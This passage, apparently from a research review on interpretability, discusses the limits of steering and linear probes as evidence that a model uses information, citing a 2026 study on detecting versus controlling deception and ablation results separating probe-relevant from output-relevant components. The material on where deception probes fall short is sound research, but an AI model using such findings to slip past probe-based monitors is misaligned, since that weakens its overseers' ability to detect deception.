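The tests also don't show that the model normally uses the information. Steering shows that a direction can change the output at a particular strength, but the model may rarely or never use the direction that way without steering. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports differences between detecting deception and controlling it.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which components of a model contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Removing components that contributed only to the probe's score sharply reduced that score in some settings. Their removal never changed the output in three of the four settings, and changed it in 25% of cases in the fourth. Removing components that contributed only to the output changed the output every time but barely affected the probe's score.

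The selection partly guarantees this result, because each group excludes components that the tracing linked to the other outcome. Many components may contribute to both outcomes. Removing the shared components changed the output in 17% to 78% of cases, so a probe can read information from parts of the model that affect its behaviour. But these parts may also have other functions, so the changes don't prove that the model relied on the concept the probe was trained to detect.
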